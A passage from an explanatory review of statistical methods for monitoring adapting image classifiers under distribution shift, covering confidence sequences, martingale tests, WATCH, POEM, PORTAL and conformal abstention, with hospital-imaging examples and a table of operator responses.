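A confidence sequence is a similar tool for estimating a quantity such as an error rate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable for a single check whose timing was chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence gives a new range after every batch, and there is a 95% chance that all the ranges contain the true value. An engineer can therefore check the latest range every day and raise an alarm when its lower end rises above a limit.

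These guarantees can fail if the inputs are related. Many martingale tests assume that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely when nothing has changed. Forecasts of 96 steps break this assumption because two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcomes. Han and colleagues ran simulations with no real change and a 5% false-alarm limit. The martingale raised an alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when the forecasts shared no outcomes, but in 58 or 59 when their outcomes overlapped. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee for a scorer that did not adapt. Repeated scans of the same patient could presumably cause a similar problem.

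False alarms matter more when software acts on them. In the same study, alarms automatically reset parts of the adapter, which sometimes made the forecasts worse.

### Bounding a changing model's error without labels

In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) use a confidence sequence to decide when an adapting model has become too inaccurate to keep using. They track the average error of all the model's versions since deployment and compare it with the original model's error on data like the training set.

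In place of labels, they use the model's uncertainty, measured as one minus its largest class probability. Call an image "suspect" if its uncertainty is above a threshold. As shares of all images,

$$\text{error} = \text{suspect} - \text{suspect but correct} + \text{not suspect but wrong}.$$

Only the first term on the right is known without labels. Schirmer and colleagues therefore measure the share of suspect but correct images on labelled data before deployment, and subtract it from the share of suspect images in deployment. The result is a lower limit on the error, assuming that the share of suspect but correct images has not grown by more than the share of images that are wrong but not suspect.

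Three invented cases show what the assumption does. In each, 8% of images were suspect but correct before deployment:

| Change in deployment | Suspect | Suspect but correct | Not suspect but wrong | True error | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise causes many errors | 40% | 12% | 10% | 38% | 32% |
| A new scanner makes the model less confident but rarely wrong | 40% | 35% | 2% | 7% | 32% |
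| The model confidently mislabels a new disease | 10% | 8% | 30% | 32% | 2% |

In the scanner case, the assumption fails and the "lower limit" is far above the true error, so the monitor could raise a false alarm. In the disease case, the assumption holds and the limit is valid, but it is far too low to raise an alarm. The method's guarantee covers false alarms but not missed ones.

Adaptation also changes the model's uncertainty, so after every update Schirmer and colleagues ran the new version on 1,000 stored, labelled images and reset the uncertainty threshold to the value that best separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The stored images stay the same, so any change in uncertainty on them comes from the model rather than the inputs. Rerunning stored prompts through an updated language model isolates changes in the model in the same way.

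They set the alarm to go off when the error had clearly risen by more than 5 percentage points, with at most a 20% chance of ever raising a false alarm. They tested it with Tent, SAR, CoTTA (which updates all of the model's weights) and SHOT (which learns partly from the model's own predicted labels):

| Data | Change | Result with all four methods |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | None | No alarm |
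| ImageNet photographs | Severe random noise | Alarm in fewer than 25 batches of 32 images |
| US school portraits, labelled by gender | Trained on 1930–1969, tested on 1970–2013 | Alarm |
| Satellite images, labelled by land use | Trained on 2002–2014, tested on 2015–2017 | No alarm; the error rose but stayed within the limit |

All of these results were correct. The alarm for severe noise came after fewer than 800 images, or about a week at a hospital that takes 100 scans a day. The alarm also worked when the researchers deliberately set Tent's learning rate too high, which made the model assign every image to the same class. An earlier label-free monitor raised a false alarm on undamaged photographs when the model was adapting with CoTTA, and it missed the severe noise in three of five cases.

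The method failed with T3A and STAD, which adapt only the final layer. Their early predictions had similar uncertainty for right and wrong answers, so the lower limit was too loose to raise an alarm even under severe shifts. Replacing uncertainty with the distance to the nearest class's typical features gave tighter limits. The method's assumption also failed throughout the severe-noise test for the unadapted model, whose threshold stayed fixed, so monitoring a frozen copy may require a different measure. Checking the assumption in deployment requires labels.

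A long period of good performance can also delay the alarm, because the method averages the error since deployment. Suppose the limit is 25%, and the error is 20% for 10,000 images and then jumps to 40%. Even with every label available, the average would not pass the limit until more than 3,300 further images had arrived. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delays may be too long where late detection has serious consequences. Their datasets contained only known classes, so the results do not show how the alarm responds to something like a new disease.

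### WATCH: adapting to changes that known cases explain

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, test whether a change in the inputs is enough to explain a change in the model's errors. Their system needs the true label of each case after the model has made its prediction. It works as follows:

1. Record the model's errors on a set of labelled calibration cases.
2. Run one martingale on the inputs alone, and a second that ranks each new error among the calibration errors.
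3. If the first martingale detects a change in the inputs, give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones.
4. Raise an alarm if the second martingale still grows past its threshold.

Suppose 80% of calibration patients are young, with an average error of 1, and 20% are old, with an average error of 3. The overall average is 1.4. If half of the new patients are old, weighting the calibration cases to match the new age mix gives an expected average of 2. An observed average of 2 therefore raises no alarm, but an average of 3 does, because the change in age mix cannot explain it.

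On medical-spending data with a mild shift, the model's prediction ranges were still as reliable as guaranteed. An ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, but WATCH did not. On CIFAR-10 photographs with changed brightness, WATCH raised an alarm for the most severe change but not for mild or moderate ones. When the relationship between inputs and labels changed, WATCH took an average of 116 to 190 cases to raise an alarm across three datasets, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracked errors directly. Prinster and colleagues later corrected their theory by adding the condition that new cases may depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. They state that the correction does not affect the experiments.

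WATCH treats a shift as harmless if known cases predict the errors well, even if the shift matters for other reasons. If harmful requests rise from 1% to 10% of traffic and resemble those in the calibration set, reweighting can account for the change and the main alarm may not go off. The martingale on the inputs may still detect the rise, so operators should report its result to people instead of using it only to start the reweighting.

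The two martingales also help identify what kind of shift has occurred. If only the error martingale grows, the relationship between inputs and labels has probably changed, as it might if a new microbe made sepsis more severe in children. If both grow, Prinster and colleagues conclude that the inputs have changed too drastically for reweighting. But a new scanner and a new disease arriving in the same week could produce the same pattern, so staff should treat this diagnosis as provisional.

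### POEM: adapting until the evidence stops growing

POEM, Bar and colleagues' method, needs no labels. Before deployment, it records the entropy of the original model's predictions on images like those in training. In deployment, it ranks the entropy of the adapted model's prediction for each new image among those values and bets with the formula above.

The size of the bet also controls the adaptation. If $\epsilon$ is the current bet, POEM moves an image at rank $u$ towards rank

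$$\tilde{u} = \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon u^2 + \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon\right)u.$$

With $\epsilon = 1$, an image at the 80th percentile has a target at the 72nd, and POEM adjusts the normalisation layers to bring the image's entropy closer to that target. With $\epsilon = 0$, the target equals the image's current percentile and the model stays the same. POEM waits for 100 images before it starts to adapt, and learns only from images with fairly low entropy.

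On severely damaged ImageNet photographs, POEM raised a vision transformer's average accuracy from 51.7% to 67.4%, compared with 64.1% for the best of the other methods. On undamaged photographs, POEM changed the model much less than Tent did.

But adaptation also stops the evidence of a shift from growing. When Bar and colleagues gave a model slightly brightened photographs, the martingale reached about $10^{200}$ without adaptation but levelled off with it. They present this as a success, which it is for brighter photographs. But if an unknown class had raised the entropies, POEM would have pushed them back towards their training values in the same way. An operator who wants both accuracy and an alarm could adapt one copy of the model and run the martingale on a frozen copy, where evidence would keep accumulating.

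POEM assumes that only the appearance of the images has changed, so it corrects any rise or fall in entropy it detects. Bar and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the mix of classes could trigger unnecessary adaptation. POEM could also miss a relevant shift, because its bet responds only to the average of $u$. For example, if blurred images have a $u$ of 0.9 and an equal number of confidently mislabelled images from a new class have a $u$ of 0.1, the average is still 0.5.

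### Using a few labels to choose for each batch

A few human labels can be enough to decide whether to adapt at all. PORTAL, introduced in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), first collects predictions from several versions of a model. It then requests a few labels, mainly for images where the versions disagree in ways that could change which version it selects, and uses the one with the highest estimated accuracy for the rest of the batch.

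PORTAL can always choose the unchanged model, which helps when matching goes badly wrong. In one test, images arrived grouped by class, so batch statistics reflected the class as well as the style of the images. A version of the model that used these statistics scored 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unchanged model and 51.3% for PORTAL. When adapting was nearly always the right choice, as on damaged CIFAR-10 photographs, PORTAL scored within 0.4 points of always adapting and used 91% fewer labels than a simpler selection method with similar accuracy.

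However, disagreement is a poor way to find unknown classes. If every version confidently gives a new disease the same wrong label, the correct label would not help to choose between them, so PORTAL is unlikely to request it. A hospital should therefore also have doctors label some randomly chosen images. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) considers how to spread a limited number of labels over time, since some batches contribute much more to adaptation than others.

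### Abstention after adaptation

Conformal prediction gives abstention a formal basis. The model outputs a set of classes instead of one answer, and the set contains the right class with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Engineers use labelled calibration cases to find the threshold that achieves this probability. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a simple rule for abstaining, in which the model passes the case on if the set is too large.

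Suppose the original model gave the right class a probability of at least 20% in nine out of ten calibration cases. The set then includes every class with a probability of at least 20%. Like the fixed confidence threshold described earlier, this cutoff can become unreliable when adaptation makes the model more confident. A set that contained two diseases may shrink to one, so the model answers without involving a doctor.

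Rerunning the calibration cases through the adapted model would correct this threshold for the change in the model. It would not correct for a change in the patients, and here current guarantees are weak:

- *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to choose which cases to answer and another to set the size of the answer sets. It assumes that the model and its confidence measure stay fixed.
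- *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes that guarantees about coverage, the chance that a prediction range contains the truth, are of little use if a shift makes the ranges very wide. It points to conformal risk control, which can in principle penalise both errors and abstentions, but requires exchangeable data.
- *CPATTA* (2025) combines conformal prediction with adaptation and states openly that adaptation under shift breaks the exchangeability assumption, so actual coverage can differ from the target. It uses weights to reduce the gap.
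- *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) drops the assumption that all cases come from one distribution, but has to learn from partial feedback as cases arrive.

Coverage is also an average over all cases. If 2% of patients have a disease outside the known classes, no prediction set can contain the right answer for them. With 90% coverage for everyone else, overall coverage would still be about 88%, and few people would notice the drop.

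Systems also handle uncertain cases differently. In a hospital that uses abstention as a safeguard, a doctor decides the case before the patient receives a result. CPATTA sends uncertain cases to human annotators, and sends them a larger share after it detects a shift, but the model has already made its prediction by then. The annotators' labels improve later predictions, but the current one stays the same unless someone goes back to correct it.

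The people who receive the cases also need enough time to read them. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* describes a threshold that balances the expected loss from an error against a fixed penalty for abstaining. If an error is 10 times as bad as sending a case to a doctor, the model should answer only when its chance of error is below 10%. But the penalty is not fixed when a shift raises abstentions from 50 to 300 a day and the doctors can read only 100. Lowering the confidence threshold until abstentions return to 50 would be another form of quantile matching, and it would send unusual cases back to the model just when doctors most need to see them. Delaying the less urgent cases or taking the model out of use for some patients would be safer.

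### Matching the response to the evidence

Operators can combine these signals. In the table below, "reference inputs" are the test objects or stored prompts described earlier, and "raw scores" come from running a frozen copy of the model on unmatched live data. If possible, the error estimate should come from a random sample of labelled cases.

| Reference inputs | Raw scores | Error estimate | Response |
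|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No worse | Leave the model alone and keep reviewing a small random sample. |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Worse | Stop adapting. Check the labels, and check whether similar inputs now have different correct answers. |
| Unchanged | Moved | No worse | Do not match to training statistics. Have people examine some of the new cases, since the mix has probably changed. |
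| Unchanged | Moved | Worse | Raise an alarm, stop adapting and send more cases to people. |
| Moved | Moved by the same amount | No worse | Correct for the equipment or model update using the reference inputs only. |
| Moved | Moved by the same amount | Worse | Make the same correction and measure the error again. Raise an alarm if it is still high. |
| Moved | Moved by a different amount | Either | Correct the part that the reference inputs explain, and investigate the rest as a change in the cases. |
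| Moved | Unchanged | Either | Investigate, because two opposite changes may be cancelling out. |

These responses are inferences from the studies above, none of which tested the table as a whole. "Unchanged" should mean that a sequential test has found no change from a fixed reference, not just that this week's data resemble last week's.

A "no worse" verdict based on the model's uncertainty deserves less trust than one based on labels, because the model can be confident when it is wrong. If operators have no labels and the raw scores have moved in a way that the reference inputs cannot explain, they should have people label some of the new cases before letting the model adapt to them.
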